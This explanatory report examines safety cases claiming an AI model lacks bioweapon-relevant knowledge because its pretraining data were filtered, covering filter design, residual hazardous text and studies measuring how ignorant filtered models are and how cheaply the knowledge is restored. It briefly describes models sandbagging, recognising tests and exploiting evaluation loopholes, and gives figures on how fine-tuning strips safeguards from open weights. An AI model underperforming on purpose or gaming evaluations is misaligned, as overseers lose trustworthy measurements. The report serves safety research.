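# Arguments that an AI model lacks dangerous knowledge because of what it was trained on

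## What does it mean to argue that a model is safe because of its training data?

A large language model learns facts and skills from the text its developer trains it to predict. All the data it learns from, at every stage of training, make up its corpus. A developer can try to keep some knowledge out of the model through pretraining data filtering, which means removing chosen material from the corpus before the model's first and longest round of training. Some developers of leading models have said publicly that they filter out harmful content. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch on filtered text to find out whether such models would durably lack knowledge related to biological weapons.

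These arguments respond to the worry that a capable model could stand in for an expert. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, multiple developers released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. If a model had never learned the relevant science, its developer might be able to rule out such help. This is an inability argument, which holds that a system is safe because it cannot cause the harm in question.

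### Safety cases

Inability arguments usually form part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable in a stated setting. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. Regulators stopped prescribing particular measures and instead set goals that each operator had to show it had met. The offshore oil and rail industries adopted safety cases after accidents of their own. The method has critics, and Habli and colleagues concede that robust evidence of its effectiveness is lacking. Safety cases can also become mere paperwork, as a review found after the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006.

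*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method to the most capable general-purpose models. It describes a safety case as having a scope (the conditions under which it holds, such as whether the public can download the model) and objectives that define "safe enough". One example objective limits the probability of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people to one in ten million per year. Arguments break the objectives into smaller claims supported by evidence. The developer has the burden of proof, so reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the case convinces them otherwise.

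*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts arguments that an AI system is safe into four kinds and explains them by asking why a robber will not steal a diamond. An inability argument claims that he can't, perhaps because he is an infant who has yet to walk. A control argument claims that he could steal it if he were free, but he is in jail. The equivalent for an AI system is monitoring or isolation. A trustworthiness argument claims that he would leave the diamond alone even if he had the chance, because he is firmly committed to obeying the law. A deference argument relies on the word of a hired security service's manager that the diamond is safe, as a regulator might one day rely on the word of a credible AI adviser.

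Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely on inability arguments first and move to the other kinds as systems grew more powerful. They rated tests of dangerous capabilities strong on practicality but weak on scalability, since a system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous abilities too. Buhl and colleagues also doubted that inability would remain the main argument in the long run. Filtering training data might be an exception, because a model might become more capable in general while staying ignorant of one subject.

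### Two routes to the same claim

The usual evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability comes from testing the finished model. In the scheme of Clymer and colleagues, a red team (people whose job is to attack the system) first lists the ways someone could use the model to cause a catastrophe. Testing those directly would be dangerous, so the team designs proxy tasks that a model would need to be able to do to carry out the real plan, such as scoring above 50% on a set of questions about bioweapon development. Developers then fine-tune the model (train it further) on demonstrations of the tasks and check that it still fails. They must also argue that fine-tuning reliably brings out hidden ability, that the model will stay incapable for as long as it is in use, and that the red team is about as inventive as real attackers. If the model fails even much easier versions of a task, small later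 improvements are less likely to matter.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works this out for cyberattacks. One of its claims is that the model cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. The proxy tasks are puzzles in which the solver must break into a system to find a hidden string. Google DeepMind has made the same kind of case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the argument is that a model covertly pursuing its own aims would need both stealth and awareness of its situation to do severe harm, and that tests indicate Gemini lacks at least one of them.

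A single demonstration proves that a model has an ability, but a failed test may mean only that the testers did not draw out the model's best performance. Goemans and colleagues distinguish the testers' lack of effort or skill from sandbagging, in which the model deliberately underperforms. In 2024 they called sandbagging hypothetical and thought the models of the day very unlikely to be capable of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it has since become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use and to find loopholes in evaluations. Attackers may also have better fine-tuning data than the testers. Goemans and colleagues give the example of a state that could use its private database of software vulnerabilities to fine-tune a model to a level of ability the developer never saw.

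The other route is to argue from how the model was made. If the corpus held nothing on a subject, and the model could not learn it in some other way, then no prompt will bring it out, however skilled the person who writes it. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) make a related point from safety engineering in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not because test planes failed to crash. They criticize safety cases for AI for relying too heavily on tests at release, and they mention changes to pretraining that limit chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) capabilities as the kind of earlier decision a case should include. Engineers who assure narrow AI systems, such as pedestrian detectors, already have to justify their training data, but they must show that the data contain enough,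 whereas a developer who filters data must show that something is absent.

The second attraction concerns open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. A control argument fails for these models because the developer can neither monitor the copies nor recall them. A trustworthiness argument is little better. Developers normally teach a model to refuse dangerous requests late in training, and Jain and colleagues, quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, found that late training tends to put a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath. Anyone who has the weights can train the wrapper away. O'Brien and colleagues report that existing methods for preventing this consistently failed within several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer, a step being one update of the weights on a small batch of text. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) likewise reports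 that unlearning, which tries to suppress knowledge after pretraining, is quick to undo, and that filtering the corpus holds up longer. Both findings concern how hard it is to put knowledge into a model that lacks it. They do not make doing so prohibitively hard, and *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) still describes the robust safeguarding of open-weight models as an unsolved problem.

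In practice the two routes overlap. O'Brien and colleagues tested the finished models to judge whether their filter had worked, so their evidence about training data rests partly on the kind of measurement that the training-data route was supposed to avoid. The training-data route also suits knowledge better than propensity. Knowledge here means precise facts that a model gets from a small share of its documents. Propensity means a tendency, such as toxicity or willingness to comply with harmful requests, which O'Brien and colleagues suspect a model can show without any precise knowledge.

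### The stages at which a model takes in data

Filtering the pretraining data does not control what a model receives later. Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. For their 6.9-billion-parameter models, which are small by current standards, O'Brien and colleagues used 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. They then used 50 billion more in a stage known as annealing or midtraining, which gave more weight to instructive and specialised material. Commercial developers then add supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and reinforcement learning, in which it adjusts its behaviour to earn a higher score. Some then use distillation, which trains a model on the outputs or predictions of others. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtered pretraining followed by the separate training of two "teacher" models, one for general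 capability and one for safety, whose abilities the developers merged into a single model by distillation. Finally, a model in use can take in search results and documents from its user, which leave its weights unchanged but can inform its answers.

### The five premises

Put in full, the argument from training data runs as follows.

1. *Definition.* The description of hazardous material covers what a misuser would need.
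2. *Inventory.* The developer knows everything that went into the model's training.
3. *Removal.* The filter took out enough of the hazardous material that the model did not learn it.
4. *Reconstruction.* The model cannot work out the removed knowledge from the data that stayed.
5. *Persistence.* Nothing after pretraining (further training, search tools, supplied documents) gives the knowledge back.

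Therefore the model lacks the knowledge that a misuser would need from it. The argument requires all five premises, so doubts about them add up. If each independently had a 90% chance of being true, there would be only about a 59% chance that all five were true. Goemans and colleagues suggest attaching probabilities to the claims in a safety case for this sort of reason, though nobody has good numbers for these premises.

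The definition premise can fail before any filter runs. If the definition of dangerous knowledge covered only dangerous viruses, a filter that applied it perfectly would still leave in texts on toxins and nerve agents, and the model could learn dangerous knowledge from them. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable knowledge has exploitable grey areas. They set the problem aside by adopting an existing target, the biology part of WMDP, which is a public multiple-choice test of knowledge that serves as a proxy for weapons-relevant knowledge.

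To see how the inventory premise could fail, suppose a developer buys science questions and answers that a contractor produced with another company's model. The developer knows the file's name and size but not what the other model drew on, and may never look at most of the answers. According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), early language models sometimes gained knowledge that seemed to be absent from their training data. From outside, it is hard to tell whether such a model found the knowledge in a document nobody had noticed, which would count against the inventory premise, or worked it out, which would count against the reconstruction premise.

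How well removal works depends on more than the number of documents a filter catches. The same paper observes that unwanted text often sits inside otherwise harmless documents, so a filter that judges whole documents must either discard a good textbook because of two pages or keep those pages. The hazardous documents that stay in the corpus are the residue. The word "enough" in the premise allows for some residue without specifying how much, and a handful of very clear documents might teach a model more than thousands of vague ones. How well filters work and what they miss have to be measured.

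A model might also be trained on a dozen ordinary microbiology papers, none of them hazardous alone, and combine them to reconstruct the procedure that the filter removed. The reconstruction premise is that a model cannot do this. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites recent evidence that language models have a surprising ability to infer general knowledge from pieces of it in their training data, and lists as an open question whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from data that passed a filter.

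Clymer and colleagues give an example of how a model's lack of dangerous knowledge may not last. A system that cannot help with a biological weapon at release keeps learning from its users, and after hundreds of conversations with biology professors it infers steps it did not know before. The safety argument can also fail more simply, without any learning, if a user pastes a paper missing from the training data into the prompt.

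### Human-audited provenance

A developer who asserts the inventory premise needs to support it with provenance, the record of where the data came from and what happened to it before training. Provenance is human-audited when people have checked the record against the data themselves and are accountable for it. Nobody can read 500 billion tokens, so in practice auditors trace samples back to their sources, confirm which filters ran on them, and read some of what the filters kept and some of what they removed.

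If AI systems label the documents, write them or choose how to mix them, the record may be longer and tidier than before, but no person can vouch for it. This weakens the inventory premise, which is a claim about what the developer knows, because a log that no one has checked gives the developer very little knowledge. It also weakens the removal premise. To estimate how much a filter missed, someone has to decide independently which documents were hazardous, and if that judge is a model much like the filter, the two may overlook the same things. The definition premise is less affected, since biologists can criticise a description of hazardous material without opening the corpus. Researchers can test the reconstruction premise by experimenting on models whose training data they do control. The persistence premise depends largely on what happens after pretraining, but every later round of training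 brings in new data, and someone again has to be able to say what those data contain.

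## How is hazardous text removed from a training corpus, and how much slips through?

A corpus can hold hundreds of millions of documents, too many for a developer to check each one carefully. Developers usually run a quick, crude check on every document and a better one on those that fail. O'Brien and colleagues built such a filter for about 410 million pretraining documents and another 89 million from the later stage of training.

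### A two-stage filter

The first stage is a blocklist of terms that suggest a document is about something hazardous. The team began with 24,453 biology papers that WMDP's creators had labelled as relevant to biological weapons. They gave 15,231 of these to Llama 3.3 70B, a language model made by Meta, and asked it to pick out scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. They then asked the same model whether each term, on its own, had to do with biological risk, and dropped terms that appeared too often in general biology papers. The final list has 6,178 terms, including unsurprising ones such as "filoviruses" (the family that includes Ebola) and everyday biology vocabulary such as "bioinformatics" and "taq dna polymerase" (an enzyme that laboratories commonly use to copy DNA).

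A program then searches every document for these terms. If it finds fewer than two, the document stays in the corpus without further checks. This happened to 91.58% of the pretraining documents and 90.64% of the later-stage documents.

Documents with two or more blocked terms can go on to the second stage, a small classifier model that scores text from 0 to 1, with higher scores for text that looks more hazardous. The team built it by fine-tuning ModernBERT-Large on 198,184 labelled examples. Nearly all the examples that experts had labelled were scientific papers, but hazardous knowledge could also appear in a lecture or a news story. The team therefore had a Llama model rewrite papers as lecture transcripts, articles and exams, and added web pages that a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, had labelled. The classifier reads long documents in pieces, and one high-scoring piece is enough to remove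 the whole document.

The team's "strong" filter uses no classifier and removes every document with two or more blocked terms, which came to 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of later-stage documents. The "weak" filter treats pretraining documents the same way but sends suspect later-stage documents to the classifier, which cut the share removed at that stage to 4.96%.

Even the version of filtering that needed the most computation, which ran both stages on all the data, used only 0.83% as much as training the model. About 70% of that was for preparing examples and training the classifier, which a developer would not have to repeat for a larger corpus. The blocklist needs only ordinary processors.

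### Recall and precision

A filter can miss hazardous documents or remove harmless ones. Its recall is the share of hazardous documents that it removes, and its precision is the share of removed documents that are hazardous. If a corpus holds 100 hazardous documents and a filter removes 300 documents, 90 of them hazardous, the filter's recall is 90% and its precision is 30%.

A developer can adjust the classifier's threshold, the score above which the filter removes a document. Lowering the threshold catches more hazardous documents but also discards more harmless ones. With a threshold of 0.5, the two-stage filter of O'Brien and colleagues removed 2.02% of later-stage documents. They preferred discarding harmless text to keeping hazardous text, so they chose 0.0105 instead, which more than doubled the share removed. The strong filter goes further by leaving out the classifier, so it removes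 every suspect document.

On a labelled test set, the blocklist had a recall of 98% and a precision of between 44% and 58%, depending on which documents the set included. Neither figure applies to the real corpus. The blocklist had already picked out every web page in the test set, so none of them could count as a miss. The 98% therefore describes scientific papers and rewritten versions of them, which come from the same collection as the papers that supplied the blocklist's terms. It does not measure how many hazardous web pages lack those terms.

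The precision figure is far too high for a different reason, which is that more than a third of the documents in the larger test set counted as hazardous, while such documents are rare in a web corpus. Suppose a corpus of 400 million documents contains 40,000 hazardous ones, or 1 in 10,000. A filter that removes 8.42% of the corpus would remove about 34 million documents. Even if it caught all 40,000 hazardous ones, its precision would be about 0.1%, and it would discard more than 800 harmless documents for every hazardous one.

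A sample of the documents removed by the two-stage filter includes harmless ones that have little to do with biology, such as a news report on oil prices during the Covid-19 pandemic, an article about a cancelled college basketball tournament, and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure the filter's accuracy on the real corpus, because labelling enough documents would have been too hard. They inferred that recall was high enough from the finished models' low scores on WMDP. Because removing nearly a tenth of the data did little harm to the models' general performance, they think that removing too little is a more common problem than removing too much.

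### Filtering documents and filtering tokens

Filters that remove whole documents miss scraps of unwanted text inside harmless ones, and a model can learn from those scraps. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* describes the case of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Its developers trained it on English documents, a few of which contained short stretches of French, such as quoted phrases, and it learned some basic French. A filter that checked the language of each document would keep these documents, since nearly all of their text is English. But a language model learns by predicting one token after another, so a French sentence in an English article teaches it French in much the same way as it would in a French newspaper.

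The example is limited as evidence about hazardous knowledge. French phrases are scattered across the web in great variety, and a model can pick up basic French a little at a time, whereas a laboratory protocol needs particular facts in the right order. Still, a count of hazardous documents would not include passages scattered in this way, so a filter could remove every document in that count and leave all of these passages in.

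The alternative is to filter individual tokens. The same paper tested this with models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. These are too small to show dangerous abilities, so the researchers used medicine as the forget domain (the knowledge to withhold) and treated nearby subjects such as biology as part of the retain domain (the knowledge to keep). With loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens as context but isn't trained to predict them. Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it. Masking keeps sentences coherent but may let the model learn something about medical terms from how they relate to the words around them. Removal prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

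Token filters need labels for individual tokens, which are harder to get than labels for documents. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features. They had another model describe each feature in words and found 600 that concerned medicine. They labelled a token medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, to catch whole phrases such as "insert the catheter" rather than only the last word. Running the autoencoder on a whole corpus would have taken too much computation, so they used its labels to train a small classifier. The classifier reads the text on both sides of a token because words like "virus" need context to distinguish their medical use from their use in computer security.

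The researchers then used each kind of filter to remove between 3% and 50% of the tokens from a training corpus, and trained models on what remained. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced biology ability less than document filtering did. The document filter did worse because it had to keep or discard mixed documents whole, not because its classifier was less accurate. On a standard score that combines precision and recall, the document classifier reached 0.94 out of 1 and the token classifier 0.89, though on different tasks.

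### How much remains

The number of hazardous documents that slip through a filter depends on its recall, the share of hazardous documents it catches, and on how many there were to begin with. If 1 in 10,000 of 400 million documents is hazardous, a filter with 95% recall catches 38,000 of the 40,000 and leaves 2,000. In a corpus ten times larger, with the same share of hazardous documents, the same filter leaves 20,000.

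| Recall | Residue from 400 million documents | Residue from 4 billion documents |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4,000 | 40,000 |
| 95% | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| 98% | 800 | 8,000 |
| 99.5% | 200 | 2,000 |

If the corpus grows tenfold, a developer who wants to keep the number of missed hazardous documents at 2,000 has to raise the filter's recall from 95% to 99.5%, which cuts the miss rate tenfold. The 1 in 10,000 share of hazardous documents is an assumption, and checking it requires reliably labelling a large sample of the corpus.

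The share of hazardous documents also probably differs between stages of training. In the experiments of O'Brien and colleagues, scientific papers made up about 23% of the later-stage text and were among the main sources of what the filters removed there. If 1 in 1,000 of the 89 million later-stage documents were hazardous, a filter with 95% recall would miss about 4,450 of them, more than twice the number left from the much larger pretraining set.

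### How many documents does it take to learn a fact?

Whether 2,000 leftover documents matter depends on how many a model needs to learn a hazardous fact. Suppose the fact appears in *m* documents and the model has to see *k* of them to learn it. A filter with recall *r* leaves *m*(1 − *r*) on average, so keeping that number below *k* requires recall above 1 − *k*/*m*. If the model needs 10 documents, recall has to exceed 90% when the fact appears in 100 documents and 99.5% when it appears in 2,000. Widely repeated facts are therefore the hardest to withhold by filtering, although a misuser could probably find them without a model's help.

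The requirement is much stricter if a model can learn a fact from one clear document, because the developer would then have to remove every copy. If a fact appears in 10 documents, a filter with 95% recall has a 40% chance of missing at least one, assuming that its misses are independent. Reducing that chance to 5% takes recall of about 99.5%, or about 99.95% if the fact appears in 100 documents.

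However, a filter's misses are probably not independent. A blocklist of English technical terms might catch every copy of a protocol in scientific journals but miss every copy that someone had rewritten in plain words. A filter can therefore have high average recall across the corpus but zero recall for a particular fact. This matters for the removal premise because a misuser may need only a few particular facts.

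There is some evidence that a small model learns little from a small residue of hazardous text. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on the full set of 24,453 labelled papers, in two passes. The models improved but still scored noticeably worse on WMDP than the model trained on unfiltered data. A residue of 2,000 documents is about a twelfth of that set. The comparison is rough, since models learn differently in a short period of fine-tuning than in pretraining. The score is also an average over about a thousand questions, so it could stay low even if a model had learned a few answers perfectly from a few documents.

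The token-filtering researchers randomly flipped some of their classifier's decisions, so that some medical tokens stayed in the corpus and some harmless ones were removed. The classifier already disagreed with their reference labels on 11% of tokens. Adding even slightly more error made filtering much less effective, though each further increase mattered less. They could compensate for a poor classifier by setting its threshold for very high recall, so that it missed few medical tokens but removed more harmless ones, because a large enough model can relearn the harmless subjects from the remaining text. But this lowered performance across the board.

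It's also unclear whether the number of leftover documents matters or only their share of the corpus. If only the share matters, a developer could keep the same filter as the corpus grows. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* provides some evidence for this. Its larger models trained on more text, and so on more of what the filter had missed, yet the gap in medical ability between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size. But the filtered models still improved at medicine as they grew, only more slowly, and a safety case depends on what a model knows rather than how far it trails another model. The researchers suggest that the trend could reverse, and that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous ability from the few samples that get through. They recommend tests on models larger than 7 billion parameters.

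For these reasons, no one can say what recall the removal premise requires. If frontier models need hundreds of clear documents to learn a protocol, a filter like the one above is probably good enough for rare protocols. If they need only one or two, no published recall figure is close to sufficient, and the blocklist's 98% figure does not apply to web pages.

### Which material counts as hazardous?

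Recall also depends on which documents a filter is supposed to catch, and so on the definition premise. In the pipeline above, the definition came from several sources, and no one wrote it out in full. The makers of WMDP chose papers on six topics, including dual-use virology (work that could serve either medicine or weapons) and viral vectors, which carry genes into cells. Llama 3.3 70B turned those papers into a list of terms. The research team then chose how many terms should trigger removal and where to set the threshold.

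Even a perfect definition of hazardous knowledge would not pick out exactly the data that give a model a hazardous ability. The token-filtering paper points out that its classifier looks for text about the subject being filtered out, but the aim is to remove text that improves a model's ability in that subject. Some of that text may not mention the subject at all.

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more explicit definition, which sorts biological knowledge into three tiers. Researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, developed it with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, RAND and other experts. The top tier, Catastrophe Avoidance, is a very small body of knowledge that includes protocols for obtaining live high-risk pathogens and detailed guidance on evading the checks that companies run on orders for synthetic DNA. *BioTIER* recommends removing this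 knowledge from pretraining data and having models refuse all questions about it, except from researchers who are verifying that the removal worked. The middle tier, Biomedical DURC (dual-use research of concern), covers subjects such as general methods for engineering viruses, and *BioTIER* recommends giving verified scientists access to it under the oversight of their institutions. The bottom tier, Related Biology, is open to everyone and includes harmless questions about alarming subjects, to show developers which questions about those subjects are safe to answer.

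Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote 542 test prompts across the tiers, and each prompt went through three rounds of review and needed consensus approval. Marshall and colleagues still acknowledge that setting the thresholds involves subjective judgement. Several AI firms helped fund development, though the researchers report that funders had no part in drawing up the tiers.

The prompts test whether finished models refuse, so they don't measure how well a filter works, but they do show that developers can overlook material that specialists consider among the most dangerous. The researchers tested 52 models and found that most answered every prompt on one top-tier theme, which the researchers leave unnamed for safety. The four models that refused most often overall also answered many of these prompts, and one answered 83%. If a developer omitted the same theme from its filter's definition,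 the material would stay in the corpus and would not be counted in the measured residue. Marshall and colleagues want developers to converge on one definition of dangerous biological content as a minimum, but they warn that a uniform approach could give everyone the same blind spots.

A filter that targeted only the top tier would remove far less text than O'Brien and colleagues did, because their blocklist picked up much ordinary virology. This would preserve more useful science, but finding the smaller target would require a much more precise classifier. It would also leave the middle tier in the corpus, including general methods for engineering viruses, from which a model might reconstruct part of the top tier. The narrower definition therefore makes it harder to argue that a model can't reconstruct what was removed.

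The middle tier is a particular problem for open-weight models, because their developers cannot verify who uses them and so must include or exclude the whole tier. The token-filtering paper suggests that a company that keeps its weights private could instead offer the public a filtered model and give trusted users a version retrained on the missing material, and that this retraining would be fairly cheap.

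## How ignorant are models trained on filtered data?

The most direct way to learn whether a filter worked is to train one model on the filtered corpus and another on the full one, then compare what they know. This is expensive because each model must be trained from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues bought the computing for their pretraining runs under a $476,000 contract.

A filtered corpus is shorter than the full one, so their filtered 6.9-billion-parameter models were trained on some of it twice to reach the same 550 billion tokens. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* withheld medicine from smaller models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. In October 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere published *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. Protein language models learn from sequences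 of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, instead of text, and biologists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. The researchers removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

### A test that models can pass by guessing

O'Brien and colleagues tested their models' knowledge with the biology part of WMDP, which has 1,273 four-option questions. Random guessing would score 25%, but they found that always choosing the longest option scores 46%, perhaps because the question writers worded the correct answers more fully. They also showed three other language models the options without the questions, and these models scored between 50% and 55%. All three chose the correct answer to the same 405 questions, nearly a third of the test.

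Shortcuts like these can make a filter look less effective than it is. On the full test, models trained with the strong and weak filters scored 40% and 41%, compared with 53% for the unfiltered model. But they scored 49% and 57% on the 405 questions that other models could answer blind, so part of their overall scores comes from guessing rather than from hazardous knowledge they kept.

The researchers therefore made two cleaner versions of the test. The first drops the 405 questions and keeps the other 868. The second, the cloze version, never shows the model the options. The researchers calculate the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, correct for the answer's length, and count the most probable answer as the model's choice. This version has 1,076 questions because it leaves out those that make no sense without their options (for example, when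 one option is "all of the above").

| Training data | Cleaned multiple choice | Cloze | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 25% | varies by test |

The filtered models scored at about chance on the cloze version. On the cleaned multiple-choice version they scored nine or ten points above chance, so filtering removed only about half of the unfiltered model's lead over chance. Filtering did not consistently lower scores on general tests of school and university subjects, common sense and reading.

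The remaining nine or ten points could come from guessing skill that the cleaning didn't remove, or from partial knowledge, which might let a model recognise an answer that it could not have produced. One failed experiment is evidence for guessing. The researchers had another model rewrite the hazardous papers with false facts and mixed the results into the later stage of training, hoping that wrong beliefs would make the right ones harder to learn. Training on these documents often raised the filtered models' scores instead. False text should not teach true facts, so the researchers suspect that it made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit the test.

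They also checked whether the filtered models scored badly because they had seen fewer test-like questions. After extra training on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents from other subjects, the filtered and unfiltered models each gained about two points, so the gap between them stayed the same.

A bigger limitation is that the unfiltered model had limited knowledge to begin with. To save money, the researchers trained it only until it passed 50% on the full test. Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model of similar size, scores 72%. On the cloze version, the unfiltered model scored only 11 points above chance, so there was little knowledge for the filter to keep out. The tests also cover only facts, and someone misusing a model might want help with planning or with interpreting a failed experiment.

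In the token-filtering paper, the largest filtered models scored near chance on questions from Indian and American medical exams. The researchers also ran a test that left less room for guessing, in which the models wrote answers to common health questions and Claude Sonnet 4, a model made by Anthropic, judged them. With token filtering, the answers were about ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's according to the main text, or up to twenty times according to a figure caption. One filtered model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Document filtering had a milder effect.

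### The gap grows with size

When two models both score near chance on an exam, their scores cannot show how much more ignorant one is than the other. The token-filtering researchers also used a measure without this problem, which they call compute slowdown. It is based on loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, which normally falls as developers use more computing for training. Suppose a filtered model trained with an amount of computing *C* reaches a certain loss on medical text. If an unfiltered model can reach the same loss with a smaller amount *C\**, the slowdown is *C* / *C\**.

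For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, the slowdown on medicine was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token filtering. The token-filtered model predicted medical text about as badly as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing.

These slowdowns can be converted into model sizes because the researchers increased the amount of text roughly in line with the number of parameters, so computing grew with the square of model size. A 30-fold slowdown makes a 1.8-billion-parameter model about as good at medicine as an ordinary model with 330 million parameters. A 7,000-fold slowdown takes it down to about 21 million. That is smaller than any model in the series, so the 7,000-fold figure probably extends the trend beyond the sizes the researchers trained and is less certain than the 30-fold one.

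A 30-fold slowdown might not be enough for a safety case about a frontier model. One-thirtieth of a very large training budget is still large, and an ordinary model trained with it could know a great deal about the subject.

Both kinds of filtering caused a larger slowdown in larger models, and in the protein study the effect also grew with model size. The study compared an unfiltered model with one trained without viral proteins at each of five sizes. At 8 million parameters, filtering raised the loss on viral proteins by only 0.006 nats (the unit of loss). At 3 billion, it raised the loss by 0.173 nats, roughly as if the model had to choose among 19% more candidates for each missing amino acid. On non-viral proteins, the difference never exceeded 0.008 nats.

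The gap widened because the unfiltered models gained more from extra size on viral proteins. Each model's score was the correlation between its predictions about mutations and laboratory measurements, which would be 1 if the model ranked every mutation correctly. From the smallest size to the largest, the correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered model and only 0.071 for the filtered one. On non-viral proteins, both rose by about 0.23. Filtering removed about two-thirds of the benefit of scale on viral proteins and almost none elsewhere, although the viral estimate comes from only 31 sets of measurements and has a wide margin of error.

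The protein researchers also found that this average hid large differences between viruses. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 78% of the increase in loss in the 3-billion-parameter model. The unfiltered models performed best on retroviruses, so filtering could reduce their performance more on that family. Filtering had much less effect on proteins from pathogens on official biosecurity control lists. In the 650-million-parameter models, it raised the loss on them by 0.070 nats, compared with 0.361 for proteins from other human-infecting viruses. A safety case that quoted only the average would overstate how much filtering had reduced the model's knowledge of the pathogens that most concern biosecurity officials.

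A separate result is more favourable to filtering. Removing only some families of viruses from the training data made the models worse at those families and left their performance on the rest mostly unchanged. This indicates that the models needed data from a family to become good at it, and did not simply carry over what they had learned from others.

### Filtering with bad labels

The protein researchers could look up which organism each sequence came from in a public database. Web text has no such record, so developers depend on a classifier to filter it. The token-filtering researchers tested what happens when that classifier is poor.

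When the researchers randomly flipped a fraction *r* of their classifier's decisions, its total error became 0.11 + 0.78*r*. The error rose by less than *r* because some flips corrected mistakes. Flipping one decision in ten raised the error from 11% to about 19%. Since the first errors do the most harm, a developer gains more from slightly improving a good classifier than from improving a bad one.

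Because a real classifier's mistakes are not random, the researchers also trained a weak classifier and used its labels to teach a much larger one. The larger classifier became more accurate than its teacher when the task was to label tokens, but worse when the task was to label whole documents. They also trained a token classifier on labels for whole sentences or documents, which are much easier to collect, and the resulting filter was only slightly worse.

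These results suggest that token filtering can work with cheap or imprecise labels. However, the original labels in these experiments came from models far more capable than the ones being trained. The researchers acknowledge that such labeling models become harder to find as the models being trained grow, and a company training the most capable model in the world would not have one.

### The cost of putting the knowledge back

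Further training may remove a filtered model's ignorance, which is one way the persistence premise can fail. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on the labelled hazardous papers for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens, and the models still remained behind the unfiltered model. Earlier studies of safeguards against dual-use biology had stopped at 3,000 steps or fewer. O'Brien and colleagues concluded that filtering resisted this kind of tampering more than ten times as well as safeguards added after pretraining.

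They also trained the models further on ordinary encyclopedia text. This left the filtered models as ignorant as before, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text. Circuit breaking, too, had probably hidden hazardous knowledge without removing it, while the filtered models had little such knowledge to recover.

The token-filtering paper found a much smaller advantage for filtering whole documents. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing document filtering took only about 1.5 times as much text as undoing unlearning. Undoing token filtering took 3 times as much when the researchers masked the medical tokens and 13 times as much when they removed them. The two studies compared filtering with different safeguards and measured success differently, so their ratios don't directly conflict. But they show that "ten times more resistant"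 depends heavily on the comparison.

Of the three studies, only the protein study measured how much computation full recovery took. Its researchers trained their filtered models on the sequences that the filter had removed and recorded when each model matched an unfiltered model of the same size. The table shows the results for models first trained without any viral proteins or their close relatives, tested on a group of viral proteins on which performance was slow to recover. An exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations.

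| Model size | Computing to recover | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 35 million parameters or fewer | under 0.04 exaFLOPs | under $0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29 to 0.44 | $1 to $1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1 to 4.6 | $14 to $15 |
| 3 billion | 14 to 24 | $47 to $79 |

The researchers calculated the price for the largest model at $4 per hour for an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, and the prices for the smaller models use the same rate. The ranges are wide because the researchers tested the models only at intervals. Recovery made the models slightly worse at non-viral proteins. The researchers tried only one approach and think cheaper ones may exist, so these prices are closer to an upper limit than a lower one.

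A filtered model regained some of the lost ability without any of the removed data. Training it on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter had allowed, raised its correlation on viral mutations from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, so a gap remained.

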